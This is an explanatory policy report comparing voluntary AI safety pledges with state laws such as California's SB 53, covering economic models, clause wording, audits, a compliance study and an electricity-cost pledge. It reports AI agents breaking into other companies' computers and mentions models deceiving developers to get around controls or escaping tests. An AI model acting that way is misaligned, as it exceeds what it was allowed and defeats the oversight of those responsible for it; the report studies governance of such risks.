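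Free riding does not always destroy an agreement. *Voluntary Agreements with Industries* (Dawson and Segerson, 2003) gives the example of two identical firms that each emit 10 units of pollution and earn $100. The regulator wants total emissions cut from 20 to 16 and will impose a tax of $4 a unit if the firms do not make the cut themselves. If both cut by 2, each earns $96. If one makes the whole cut of 4, it earns $84 and the other keeps its $100. If neither cuts, the tax leaves each with $64.

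Each firm would prefer that the other make the cut, but if its rival refuses, it still earns more by making the cut alone ($84) than by paying the tax. One firm will therefore probably make the whole cut, which meets the regulator's target but costs more in total than if the firms had shared the work. With a stricter target of 12, a firm acting alone would earn $36, the same as under the tax needed to reach that target. It would then have no reason to act, and the agreement could collapse.

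The encouraging part of this result does not carry over easily to AI. One factory's extra cuts can make up for another's inaction because emissions add up to a single total. But if one developer releases an agent that breaks into other companies' computers, a rival's extra testing does not undo the harm. Microsoft and Amazon did not join the 2026 accord, and the six signatories cannot supply the missing audits for them.

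### Doing just enough to prevent a law

Companies can also try to prevent a law without making a deal with anyone. Economists call this preemption, but "forestalling" is clearer here because preemption also means federal law overriding state law. Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett (2000), in *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare*, argue that companies cut pollution voluntarily so that campaigners will not think a political fight is worthwhile. In their model, companies first choose how much pollution to cut. Consumers see the result and decide whether to spend time and money organising and lobbying for more. The companies therefore need to cut only enough that what consumers could still gain from a law would not justify campaigning for it. If organising takes enough time and money, the companies do not need to cut pollution at all.

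To test this, Maxwell and colleagues looked at 17 toxic chemicals with no regulatory limits on their release. American factories cut their releases of these chemicals by 40 per cent between 1987 and 1992. Maxwell and colleagues used membership in conservation groups as a measure of the threat of regulation, and found that releases per dollar of goods shipped were lower in states where more people belonged to such groups. They used a statistical method meant to allow for the possibility that cleaner states attract environmentalists. The cuts were not purely voluntary, because a federal statute had required factories to report their releases since 1987, and Maxwell and colleagues thought the published figures had made regulation more likely in most states.

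They are fairly optimistic about the results. Under certain conditions, both the companies and the public end up better off than after a political battle, because neither side has to pay for one. They therefore favour letting companies coordinate their voluntary efforts, since a company acting alone is tempted to leave the work to others.

*Preempting Uncertain Regulatory Threats* (Lyon and Maxwell, 2004) shows that a stronger threat of law does not always produce more voluntary effort, although several scholars cited in *Voluntary Pollution Control under Threat of Regulation* (Segerson, 2018) think it should. Suppose again that a law would require 10 units of effort, and that campaigning for it costs supporters as much as one unit is worth to them. If a campaign would have a 15 per cent chance of success, the industry can prevent it by volunteering about 3.3 units, which is cheaper than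 risking the law. At 50 per cent, it would have to volunteer 8 units at a cost of 32, while risking the law has an expected cost of only 25, so it volunteers nothing and fights the bill. At 90 per cent, volunteering nearly 9 units is again cheaper than risking the law. The industry in this model has to satisfy campaigners who will otherwise fight, whereas Segerson and Miceli's company faces a regulator who can settle for less.

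Early voluntary steps can also weaken a later pledge. In Fleckinger and Glachant's model, the regulator decides how hard to push for a law. Once a company has adopted some safety measures on its own, the regulator has less to gain from a law and pushes less hard for one. Suppose the company in the first example adopts 2 units of safety measures on its own, and this reduces the chance of a law from 0.36 to 0.25. The most it will then accept in negotiations is about 5.3 units in total, down from 6. Fleckinger and Glachant conclude that such early steps reduce social welfare when a negotiated agreement follows, but improve it when the government's only tool is a law.

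In *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*, Malhotra, Monin and Tomz (2018) tested part of this theory with experiments on voters, activists and government officials. Relatively modest voluntary environmental programmes made all three groups less inclined to seek much stricter government rules. The effect was strongest when every company in an industry took part. This suggests that the absence of Microsoft and Amazon makes the 2026 accord less useful for holding off a law, as well as less protective.

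A pledge that forestalls a law may only postpone it. In the past, some laws came later and others never came. Egorov and Harstad (2017) modeled how companies, activists and regulators respond to one another over time in *Private Politics and Public Regulation*, and found that the possibility of self-regulation saves administrative costs but also causes delay. Delay matters more when more harm accumulates in the meantime, and frontier models change a great deal in the two or three years a bill can take.

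## How precisely AI safety pledges and AI laws are worded

Measuring how much of a pledge a company has kept requires first deciding what counts as keeping it. A precise clause specifies who must do what, to which models and by when. Some clauses in the AI pledges are this precise, unlike some clauses in the AI laws.

### The 2023 commitments

The 2023 commitments exist in two versions, published the same day. The White House fact sheet gives each promise a sentence or two, and a longer document adds details that change what several of the promises mean. The table combines both versions.

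| Promise | Main details | What the company decides for itself |
|---|---|---|
| Test models before release | Company staff and independent experts try to make the model misbehave, on topics such as biological weapons and hacking | How much testing is enough, and whether a bad result stops the release |
| Share information on risks | Set up or join a forum with other companies | What to share, and how soon |
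| Protect model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model | Limit access to staff who need it, and guard against insiders | How strong the protection must be |
| Encourage outsiders to report flaws | Offer bounties, contests or prizes | How quickly to fix what they find |
| Label AI-made content | Use watermarks or records of origin | When to start |
| Publish reports on models | Cover abilities, limits and suitable uses for each significant release | How much detail to give |
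| Prioritise research on harm to society | Include bias, discrimination and privacy | How much to spend |
| Help with society's greatest challenges | Examples include cancer and climate change | Nearly everything |

The promises on bounties and public reports are the easiest to check, because a bounty programme or a report either exists or does not. A promise to "prioritise" research is much harder to check, because the text does not specify what the research should come ahead of. A company could keep the last promise by selling almost any useful product.

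The longer document also narrows some promises. According to the fact sheet, the companies would make sure "that users know when content is AI generated". The longer document limits this to audio and visual content, so a company that never labels AI-generated text has not broken the promise. A journalist who read only the fact sheet could easily accuse that company of breaking it.

Promises that refer to particular models also apply only to generative models that are "overall more powerful than the current industry ...". The document gives GPT-4, Claude 2, PaLM 2 and Titan as examples of that frontier, with DALL-E 2 for images. It provides no test of overall power, and "current" could mean either July 2023 or the day a company releases its model. The July 2023 reading would cover nearly every large model since. If "current" means the day of release, a company whose new model is slightly weaker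 than a rival's best has no duty to test it, even if it is far more capable than GPT-4. The list of named models favours the July 2023 reading, but no one is responsible for deciding which reading applies.

The testing promise also applies only to major public releases, so it does not cover models that a company is using internally or still evaluating. Several of the 2026 break-ins happened at that stage.

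The commitments end once regulations cover substantially the same issues, but the clause does not settle when that condition is met. California's SB 53 covers dangerous capabilities, the security of model weights and public reports, but not bias or watermarks. A signatory could argue that its promise to publish reports has lapsed because a law now requires them. A critic could reply that the companies did not mean a single state's statute, or that the eight promises can only lapse together.

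The commitments leave a gap on outside testing. O'Brien and Miller, covering the announcement in July 2023, wrote that the companies had not detailed who would audit their technology. The gap remained as more companies joined. The White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) announced a second group that September: Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI. Apple joined in July 2024.

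### The 2026 accord

The 2026 accord is shorter. Its terms fill one page and its signatures another, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). Sundar Pichai signed for Google, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Elon Musk for xAI and Jensen Huang for Nvidia. The accord was the first White House safety pledge for xAI, which never joined the 2023 commitments. Microsoft and Amazon signed in 2023 but not in 2026.

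The accord drops much of what the companies promised in 2023, including watermarks, research on bias and the protection of model weights. It concentrates on how a company supervises its own models. Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) gives the fullest account of its terms. The duties apply to companies that train and deploy frontier models, but the accord sets no threshold of computing power or revenue for a frontier model. This hardly matters for OpenAI or Anthropic, but Nvidia mainly sells chips and trains models as a sideline, so it can decide for itself which of its models count, if any.

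The clause on internal controls is the most detailed. Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) quotes it as committing each company to "robust internal controls" that monitor the "capabilities and alignment" of its models during training and deployment. Alignment here means whether a model behaves as its developer intends. Because the clause covers training, it applies to models that the public has never seen, unlike the 2023 testing promise. It gives cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats as examples, introduced by the words "areas like", so a company may add nuclear weapons to the list, but nobody could show that it was required to.

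The same clause contains the accord's most specific promise, that the controls will ensure models do not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways". Mascellino links this wording to recent break-ins by AI agents, including four that Anthropic had reported, and to a test incident at Meta. A new break-in would be strong evidence that a signatory's controls had failed, but it might not prove that the company had broken its promise. The company promised to implement controls, and it could reply that they were robust and the model got past them anyway.

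Each company must also "empower an internal team" to check that the controls work and that "any issues are remediated". A team of two people who report to the head of product sales would meet this requirement. The clause does not give the team power to delay a release. It also sets no time limit for repairs, so a company could leave a known fault in place for a year and still claim to be fixing it.

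The board committee must be "independent", another word the accord does not define. American stock exchanges define an independent director of a listed company, mainly by excluding people who have recently worked for the company or received large payments from it. The accord does not adopt those rules. Even under them, Zuckerberg can choose Meta's independent directors, because he holds a majority of the votes at the company.

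The accord does not bar a company from releasing a model whose controls an auditor has just found faulty, and it has no end date or procedure for leaving. The companies agreed to meet regularly to update their standards, but the accord does not specify how often. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) calls the pact "deliberately light-touch" and its mention of future laws or regulations "vague".

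The accord that the chief executives signed also does not require the labs to report accidents to the government. Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, reported that two weeks later the White House task force on AI told the labs to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated".

### The December deadlines

The table lists the deadlines that the companies agreed on 3 December 2026 with the task force chaired by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Stan and The Jerusalem Post both reported the deadlines from a White House statement. The right-hand column shows what the deadlines leave unsettled.

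| Date | What each company is to do | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety | Its size, powers and place in the company |
| 31 December 2026 | Hire an external auditor | Who qualifies, and when the audit must finish |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a roadmap and timeline for technical controls | How long the timeline may be |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls | How strict the minimum must be |
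| 31 January 2027 | Aim to hold a board committee meeting to review compliance | Whether the meeting must happen, and what follows from it |

The wording becomes weaker as the tasks become harder. Forming a team and hiring an auditor are specific acts to be completed by the date. The roadmap only has to exist, so a company could meet the deadline by announcing that its controls will be ready in 2030. The standards are "internal", which suggests each company will write its own.

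The order of the dates is also a problem. An auditor hired on 31 December may have to wait a month for the standards for judging the controls, so the committee may review the company's compliance before the auditor has any findings. The committee could meet on time and record that the company had complied, based on what the company's own staff said.

Only the roadmap comes with a promise to make an announcement, so a company could hire an auditor without naming it, and outsiders would have to take the company's word that the auditor existed. The dates also do not repeat, so a company that completes one audit in 2027 has no stated duty to commission another in 2028.

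### What the state laws require

California's SB 53 defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, counting both the original training and later refinement. If a company uses 7 × 10²⁵ operations to train a model and another 4 × 10²⁵ to improve its reasoning, the total is 1.1 × 10²⁶. Neither stage crosses the threshold alone, but the company has trained a frontier model and the Act applies to it.

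Some duties apply to every developer of such a model. The heavier ones apply only to a "large frontier developer", which had revenue of more than $500 million in the previous year, counting its affiliates. Each large developer must write a safety framework, publish it and follow it. The framework has to describe, among other things:

- how the company decides that a model is dangerous;
- what it does to reduce the danger;
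- how it protects unreleased model weights;
- how it uses outside assessors;
- how it manages the risks of using its models internally.

With each new frontier model, a large developer must also publish a summary of its catastrophic risk assessment and disclose how much outside evaluators were involved. The Act defines catastrophic risk as the risk of a single incident causing death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also be of a kind the Act lists, such as a model providing expert-level help with a biological weapon or escaping its developer's control.

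New York's RAISE Act was amended before it took effect, which brought its terms close to those of California's law. Both laws set the same revenue threshold and require a published framework, but New York's gives companies much less time to report a serious incident. The period starts when the company learns of the incident, so a developer with poor monitoring may report it long after it happened without missing the deadline.

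| | 2026 accord | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who has duties | Six signatories | Developers above 10²⁶ operations, with most duties reserved for those above $500 million in revenue | Mainly frontier developers above $500 million in revenue |
| What they must publish | A roadmap for controls | A safety framework, and a report with each new frontier model | A safety framework |
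| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | None | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger to life | 72 hours |
| Outside audit | Hire an auditor by 31 December 2026 | Not required | Not required |

Illinois's SB 315 resembles both laws, but it is the first state law to require large frontier developers to undergo an independent audit every year, starting in 2028.

Vague words matter less in a law that officials can enforce. SB 53 contains many, such as "material" and "reasonable", but a court can decide what they mean in a particular case, and companies can rely on that decision later. Each signatory to the accord will probably interpret "robust" in its own way for as long as the accord lasts.

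### An external audit under the accord and the Illinois law

Outside audits appear in state and federal drafts as well as in the accord, according to The News International's *Can Trump's voluntary AI safety agreement be enforced?* (2026). The term can cover very different exercises, depending on who does the audit, what they examine, when they finish and who reads the report.

Under the accord, each company is to "partner with an independent external auditor or evaluator". Human Resources Director's *Trump says AI firms will self-police, so employers should too* (2026) notes that the pact names no auditors. The company chooses the auditor and presumably pays it. The clause does not exclude a consultancy that designed the controls it is inspecting, or that hopes to sell the company other services. The two roles may also differ, since an evaluator usually tests what a model can do, while an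 auditor checks whether an organisation follows its rules.

The Illinois law makes independence a legal requirement. If a developer hired a firm with a stake in the result, the state could dispute the firm's independence, and a court could rule on it. American law on company accounts sets out a similar requirement in detail. Under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, an accounting firm may not both keep and audit a listed company's books, and the partner in charge of an audit must hand over to someone else after five years. Congress passed those rules after the collapse of Enron, whose auditor had earned large consulting fees from the company.

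The accord's auditor is to assess whether the controls, monitoring and detection "are operating as intended", and the company decides what is intended. If a developer sets a rule that staff will review one in every hundred sessions in which its agents use the internet, it passes once the auditor confirms that they did. The clause does not require the auditor to consider whether the other 99 sessions needed review.

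A legal audit can have the same weakness if it only tests whether a company followed its own framework, because an auditor could report that the company fully complied with a weak one. These laws require companies to publish their frameworks, so the public could at least read them and outside experts could criticise a company for aiming too low. Under the accord, the standards for the controls may remain private.

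The two texts differ most on timing. The accord's signatories must hire an auditor a year before the Illinois requirement begins, but the auditor has no deadline for finishing. The Illinois law gives developers longer to prepare but then requires an audit every year. Annual audits can show whether a company corrected the faults found in the previous audit. They also cover models that did not exist when the company hired its auditor, which matters because a leading model may be superseded within a year.

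Under the accord, the auditor's findings go to the board committee. According to the accord, the four layers will give customers and the public confidence in the technology, but it includes no promise to show them a report. The directors could learn that half the controls had failed, order repairs and tell nobody outside the company. They might have good reason to keep some details private, since thieves could use a list of security holes, but they could still publish a summary.

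SB 1047, an earlier California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024, shows how a legislature can specify what an audit must involve. It would have given an independent auditor access to a developer's unredacted safety documents every year. The auditor would have had to list any breaches of the law and assess the company's internal controls, and the lead auditor would have had to sign the report. The company would then have published a redacted copy and sent it to the state's attorney general. A similar clause would remove most of the doubts about the accord's audits, and the signatories could adopt one without waiting for a law.

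### Gaps in the laws

Exact numbers make a law easy to apply, but they also let companies see where its duties stop. A start-up could raise billions from investors, train a model with well over 10²⁶ operations and sell nothing for two years. California's SB 53 would require it to report serious incidents but, because it had no revenue, not to publish a safety framework. The computing threshold has a similar weakness, because developers can train a small model on a large one's answers (distillation) and get much of the large model's ability with a fraction of the computing power. The small model may fall below the threshold even though it is nearly as dangerous. SB 53 partly addresses this by requiring a state department to review the definitions every year, but only the legislature can change them.

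The $1 billion threshold in the definition of catastrophic risk applies to a single incident. If an AI agent stole $200,000 from each of 10,000 small businesses in separate attacks, the losses would total $2 billion, but a developer could argue that each attack was its own incident, far below the threshold.

Self-written frameworks leave companies considerable freedom. SB 53 requires large developers to describe their approach to certain subjects but seldom specifies what that approach must be. A developer can comply fully even if it sets a very high bar for calling a model dangerous. It can also change its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. Companies may redact what they publish to protect trade secrets or security. They must send summaries of the risks from internal use to the state every three months, or on "another reasonable schedule" that they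 choose.

The reporting rules can miss events that most people would consider serious. SB 53 requires a report on four kinds of critical safety incident:

- somebody gains access to a model's weights or steals them, and death or injury results;
- a catastrophic risk comes about and causes harm;
- a developer loses control of a model, and death or injury results;
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

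The accord addresses break-ins by AI models better than California's law does. Its controls are meant to prevent a model from entering another company's computers, as happened at Hugging Face. That break-in caused no known deaths or injuries and nothing close to $1 billion in damage, so under the law the state could require a report only if OpenAI's agents had deceived OpenAI itself and the deception pointed to a greater risk of catastrophe. Lawyers could dispute whether those conditions were met. California's legislators wrote their definition in 2025, before these break-ins, while the companies wrote theirs afterwards.

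Exemptions for research create another gap. SB 53 does not require companies to report deception that occurs during an evaluation designed to provoke it. This is sensible, because companies would otherwise have to report their own successful tests, but it gives them a reason to describe an embarrassing incident as part of a test. The RAISE Act exempts accredited universities engaged in academic research. The European Union's AI Act excludes research, testing and development before a product reaches the market, but it does cover tests in real-world conditions. It is unclear whether that Act would cover an agent that escapes from a laboratory test and breaks into a real company's computers.

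A signatory could make a pledge legally binding by adding it to the framework it publishes under California's SB 53, which requires large developers to follow their published frameworks. For example, if Anthropic or Google committed in its framework to a yearly outside audit by a set date and to publishing the findings, skipping the audit would violate the law. The company could later remove the commitment, but it would have to publish the change and explain it.

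## Whether AI companies did what they pledged in 2023

The 2023 commitments included no procedure for checking whether companies kept them, so researchers had to devise one. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored all 16 signatories on what each had published about its own conduct by the end of 2024. On average the companies earned 53 per cent of the available points. OpenAI came first with 83 per cent and Apple last with 13 per cent.

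### How the study scored companies

Wang and colleagues split the eight commitments into 30 indicators taken from the White House text. For example, they split the promise to protect model weights into three indicators: secure storage, a programme to detect insider threats, and limits on which staff have access. A company earned one point for each indicator that its public documents showed it met, and zero otherwise.

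The researchers had to set their own standards for awarding each point. For example, a company earned the point for "empowering" its trust and safety team if it named such a team and showed that the team had adequate resources or the authority to act. The standards were generally low, and the researchers gave credit for a helpful step even when the company's other conduct undercut it. Meta earned the point for protecting children because it works with two child safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents anyone from detecting some abuse.

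The researchers counted only evidence that a company had released itself, such as blog posts, technical reports and usage policies, and ignored leaks, press reports and outside analysis. A company could therefore raise its score by publishing more. The researchers read each company's main documents, then used an AI search service to look for anything they had missed and checked the results themselves.

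Two of the four authors separately scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator, and recorded a source and a quotation for each score. They agreed on 363, or 76 per cent, and all four authors settled the rest by discussion. Random guessing would have produced agreement about half the time. Wang and colleagues attribute much of the disagreement to ambiguous wording in the commitments.

### The scores

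| Joined | Companies and scores (per cent) | Group average |
|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | OpenAI 83, Anthropic 80, Google 77, Microsoft 73, Amazon 67, Meta 67, Inflection 37 | 69 |
| September 2023 | IBM 53, Nvidia 50, Salesforce 50, Palantir 47, Cohere 43, Scale AI 40, Adobe 37, Stability AI 37 | 45 |
| July 2024 | Apple 13 | 13 |

Apple had only five months between signing and the end of the study, which may explain part of its low score.

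The paper's final overall average is 53.3 per cent, as given in its results section. The individual scores add up to 256 points out of 480, which confirms this figure. The abstract on the conference website gives 52 per cent, a figure left over from the first version, and the abstract of the published conference paper gives 54.

The companies did much better on some commitments than on others:

| Commitment | Average score | Details |
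|---|---|---|
| Label AI-made content | 92% | Half the companies make no audio or images and earned full marks automatically |
| Publish reports on models | 64% | All 16 described what their models can do; five reported safety evaluations |
| Prioritise research on harm to society | 55% | Only Google and Inflection showed that they had empowered a trust and safety team |
| Share information on risks | 53% | Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they shared non-public information with the government |
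| Test models before release | 35% | Only OpenAI and Anthropic covered every risk that the commitment names |
| Help with society's greatest challenges | 35% | No company earned the point for helping citizens understand AI |
| Encourage outsiders to report flaws | 34% | Eight companies scored zero |
| Protect model weights | 23% | Ten companies scored zero |

The paper's abstract reports lower scores for model weights, with an average of 17 per cent and 11 companies at zero. The figures differ because the researchers gave Palantir all three points by default, having decided that it did not develop frontier models, but did not update the abstract. The lower average is the better guide because Palantir's points do not reflect its security. Among the other 15 companies, the average is 18 per cent.

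Automatic points also raise the overall average. Eight companies received all four points on labelling because they make no audio or images, and Palantir automatically received its three points on model weights. Excluding those 35 points, the companies earned 221 out of 445, or about 50 per cent.

All 16 companies met two of the indicators. One was joining a forum for sharing information, which they met by belonging to a government-run consortium on AI safety. The other was describing what their models could do, which they had a commercial reason to do anyway. Far fewer published the results of attempts to make their models misbehave, which might put customers off.

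### Whether signing made the difference

Wang and colleagues suspect that the July 2023 signatories scored so much higher than the September group because the July companies' business practices already fitted the commitments better. If so, the gap reflects a selection effect, since the White House first approached the companies that were already doing most of what it wanted. Extra time does not explain the gap, as both groups had more than 15 months before the study's cut-off date.

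Inflection signed in July 2023 alongside the leading labs but scored 37 per cent, below both the September group's average and the 74 per cent average of the other six July signatories. This suggests that signing early was not enough to produce good conduct. But Inflection is only one company, and Microsoft hired most of its staff in March 2024, which left few people to carry out its promises or write about them.

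Some of the conduct that earned points came before the pledge. The researchers' automated search covered company conduct from the start of 2023, half a year before the first signing. Salesforce earned its point for protecting children through its role in an industry task force, based on evidence from 2019. OpenAI published a detailed safety report on GPT-4, including tests by outside experts, in March 2023.

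The link between Frontier Model Forum membership and high scores is harder to interpret. The six July signatories other than Inflection were all members by the end of 2024, and they had the six highest scores. The pledge asked companies to create or join such a forum, so it may have caused some of their later cooperation. Membership itself earned them two of the 30 points, but leaving out those two indicators narrows the score gap between members and non-members only slightly, from 34 percentage points to about 30.

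A stronger test would compare signatories with similar companies that refused to sign, or compare each company's conduct before and after it signed. The study does neither, because every company in it had signed and the researchers scored each of them once.

The scores also provide a rough estimate of k, the share of a pledge that companies keep. In the earlier bargaining example, if k is 53 per cent, a pledge is better than waiting for a law with less than about a 28 per cent chance of passing. For the forum's members, whose k is 74 per cent, that threshold is about 55 per cent. Both thresholds are too high if companies would have done much of the work anyway.

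### When a low score means silence

The study's main limitation is that it measures disclosure. Only one of the eight commitments, on public reporting, required companies to publish anything, so a company could keep its other promises in private and still score zero on them. Salesforce, for example, said it had carried out 19 internal exercises in which staff tried to make its systems misbehave. It earned no point for them because it had not shown that they covered misuse, harm to society and national security.

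Companies' silence is easiest to excuse when it concerns how they protect model weights, since a detailed account of their defences could help a thief. Meta's score of zero is also less worrying than it looks, because the pledge covered only proprietary and unreleased weights, and Meta was releasing the weights of its leading models at the time. But at least one developer disclosed something on each of the three security indicators, and Wang and colleagues conclude that others could probably disclose more without weakening their security.

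Asking the companies directly produced similar results. In July 2024 the journalist Melissa Heikkilä, writing in MIT Technology Review, asked the first seven signatories what they had done, and all but Inflection replied. According to Wang and colleagues, Heikkilä found evidence of progress on testing and watermarks, but less on sharing information, rewarding outsiders who report flaws and publishing reports. The companies had a chance to describe good work they had not publicized, which suggests that such work does not explain all the low scores.

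A high score can also mislead, because the researchers did not inspect any company's systems. A company that described a safeguard well could earn the point even if the safeguard worked badly. The researchers did reject some of the companies' claims. Meta, for example, said it had kept its promise to share information by publishing material about its models, but the researchers gave credit only for sharing information that was not already public.

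They made three recommendations for future pledges:

- State each goal precisely, and say what evidence would show that a company has met it.
- Match the promises to the company. A promise to guard model weights means little for a company that mostly uses other developers' models.
- Let the public check. Companies could, for example, publish a report six months after signing that lists what they did for each promise and what they changed because of it.

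Anthropic already had a web page linking its promises to its actions, which Wang and colleagues cited as a model for other companies. A report on what had changed would also reduce the selection effect, because companies would have to separate new work from old.

### The Secure by Design pledge

The federal Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) had already tried a similar approach with software companies. In May 2024, 68 of them signed its Secure by Design pledge, promising to show measurable progress on seven security goals within a year. The goals included getting more customers to use multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides a password, and reducing the use of default passwords. Unlike the 2023 commitments, this pledge had a deadline and required companies to show their progress publicly.

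Six months after CISA launched its secure-by-design pledge, 248 companies had signed. In The Record's interview *CISA's Jack Cable on secure-by-design pledge progress*, Cable, a senior adviser who helped lead the effort, counted "maybe 15 or so" reports that showed concrete progress. That is about 6 per cent of signatories, although none had yet reached its deadline. Cable said the work had "exceeded expectations" and praised Fortinet, a security company, for requiring customers to receive automatic updates.

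Cable planned for CISA to publish a page linking to progress reports, so that customers could see who had published nothing, rather than remove companies that failed to deliver. This works only if the page is complete. CISA's *Secure by Design Progress Reports* lists ten companies, fewer than Cable had counted at the halfway point. It omits Google, whose work Cable had praised, and Okta (2025), an identity software company that published a full-year update on all seven goals. A company's absence therefore does not show that it broke its promise, and the list is too incomplete to give a reliable compliance rate.

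The page states that CISA neither enforces the pledge nor verifies that companies follow it, so a company's presence there does not show that it kept its promise. Cable had hoped a civil society group would provide an independent view, because CISA did not want to judge a pledge it had organised.

The reports describe real changes. Okta tied administrators' sessions to the internet address they signed in from, which makes a stolen session harder to use. Snowflake, a data storage company, announced that by November 2025 it would block sign-ins that used only a password. But Snowflake had another strong reason to act, because thieves had used stolen passwords to enter many of its customers' accounts in 2024. As with the AI commitments, the reports give clearer evidence of companies' actions than of their reasons.

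### Compliance with California's publication duty

Companies can also fail to comply with a statute. Since January 2026, SB 53 has required large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. Anthropic published one for the law in December 2025, and OpenAI published its Frontier Governance Framework in May 2026. Google, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI already had safety frameworks when the law took effect, after making voluntary promises at an international summit in Seoul in 2024. An older framework satisfies the law only if it covers everything the law requires, so having one does not prove compliance.

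A full count would also need a definite list of the companies the law covers. In *Trust but Verify*, Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) write that the choices California faces as it puts the law into practice include which companies should be covered and how detailed the frameworks should be.

The known allegations of a breach were made against OpenAI by the Midas Project, a non-profit watchdog. The first followed the release of the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026. OpenAI had rated the model a "high" cybersecurity risk under its Preparedness Framework, an older safety policy. According to *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026), the Midas Project argued that this rating required extra safeguards against the model deceiving people or sabotaging safety research, and that OpenAI had released the model without them.

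OpenAI replied that the safeguards applied only if a model could also work independently for long periods, and that this one could not. It admitted that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and that it had no definitive test for such independence and used proxy measures instead. The Midas Project pointed out that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had already topped public rankings for completing tasks on its own. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, read the documents and did not find them ambiguous.

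The second set of allegations depends less on interpretation. In the framework it published in May, OpenAI said it would assess each new model and assign it a tier from one to three for each of four kinds of risk: cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Nolan and Forlini, 2026) found no such tiers in the safety reports for three later releases: a preview of GPT-5.6 in June, GPT-5.6 in July and GPT-6 Astra in September. The Midas Project alleged at least three violations.

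OpenAI said it was "confident" that it complied with the law. It had assessed GPT-5.6 and Astra under its Preparedness Framework, which it called the foundation of its approach, and had given Astra the highest rating for cyber risk. But that framework has no category for loss of control, a danger that became prominent in July when OpenAI's own agents broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI may have assigned the tiers privately, which might satisfy its promise to assess each model, but SB 53 separately requires a developer to publish a summary of its catastrophic risk assessment with each new frontier model.

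OpenAI had lobbied against SB 53 before it passed. Fortune (2026) reported that in August 2026, three weeks before the second set of allegations, OpenAI said the law should go further. The Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had not followed rules it had written for itself. Tyler Johnston, the group's founder, said that under the law it was "totally up to them to choose what the rules are".

These remain allegations. When the first appeared, the California attorney general's office told Nolan that it could not confirm or deny any investigation. The office sued OpenAI in November 2026, but *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (California Attorney General's Office, 2026) describes a broader accusation, that the company misled and endangered the public by developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards.

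Outsiders can check only part of what the law requires. They could spot the missing tiers because OpenAI had published both the promise and the safety reports. But developers' reports to the state on the risks of using models internally are confidential, and SB 53 does not require outside evaluation. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) warns that a developer could understate those risks if no outsider can check its account. It argues that the incentive to do so is weak, because regulators could later use the written record against the company.

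The selection effect also complicates the evidence on laws. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* found that the state AI bills that became law were modest and matched what the industry already did, while stricter bills failed. A developer that complies with SB 53 may therefore have changed very little. OpenAI's May framework is some evidence of change, since it added loss of control to the risks the company had promised to assess. But California's law may not be the only cause, because the same four risk categories appear in the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose models.

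## The pledge on data centre electricity costs

Seven companies signed the Ratepayer Protection Pledge, a promise about electricity costs, in March 2026. A ratepayer is anyone who pays an electricity bill. Outsiders can rarely see whether a company kept a promise about AI safety, but this promise should eventually affect what people pay for electricity. According to Inside Climate News' *Big Tech Signs Trump Pledge to Pay Data-Center Power Costs*, Trump said at the signing that data centres "need some P.R. help" because people think a new one will raise their bills.

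### How a data centre raises other people's bills

The two main parts of an electricity bill are delivery, which pays for the wires, and supply, which pays for the power. In *Data centers and your electric bills*, written for an Illinois consumer group, Sherman (2026) explains that data centres can raise both.

Regulators let a utility charge its customers as a whole for what it spends on the grid, plus a profit. Suppose a utility's grid costs $600 million a year and its customers use 20 million megawatt-hours (MWh). The delivery charge is then $30 per MWh, and a household that uses 10 MWh a year pays $300. Now suppose a new data centre uses another 5 million MWh a year and needs grid upgrades that cost $250 million a year. If everyone pays the same charge, it rises to $34 per MWh ($850 million divided by 25 million MWh). The data centre then pays $170 million a year, which is $80 million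 less than its upgrades cost.

| Case | Charge per MWh | Household's yearly delivery cost |
|---|---|---|
| Before the data centre | $30 | $300 |
| Everyone shares upgrades of $250 million a year | $34 | $340 |
| Everyone shares upgrades of only $100 million a year | $28 | $280 |
| The data centre pays for its $250 million of upgrades and nothing else | $30 | $300 |
| The utility makes the $250 million of upgrades, but the data centre never opens | $42.50 | $425 |

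A data centre can lower other people's bills if the grid upgrades it needs are cheap, because it helps pay for the existing grid. The worst case for households is an upgrade built for a customer who never arrives. The Regulatory Assistance Project's *Ratepayer protection reality part 1* notes that much of the country suffered in the 1980s when forecasts of rapid demand growth proved wrong.

Supply costs can rise even if a data centre pays for all the power it uses. In many regions, power plants earn part of their income from capacity auctions, which pay them to be available in a future year, and every buyer pays the same price. Suppose existing customers need 100,000 megawatts (MW) of capacity at $50 per MW per day. If data centres then add 5,000 MW of demand and the price doubles to $100, they pay $500,000 a day for their own capacity, but existing customers pay an extra $5 million a day.

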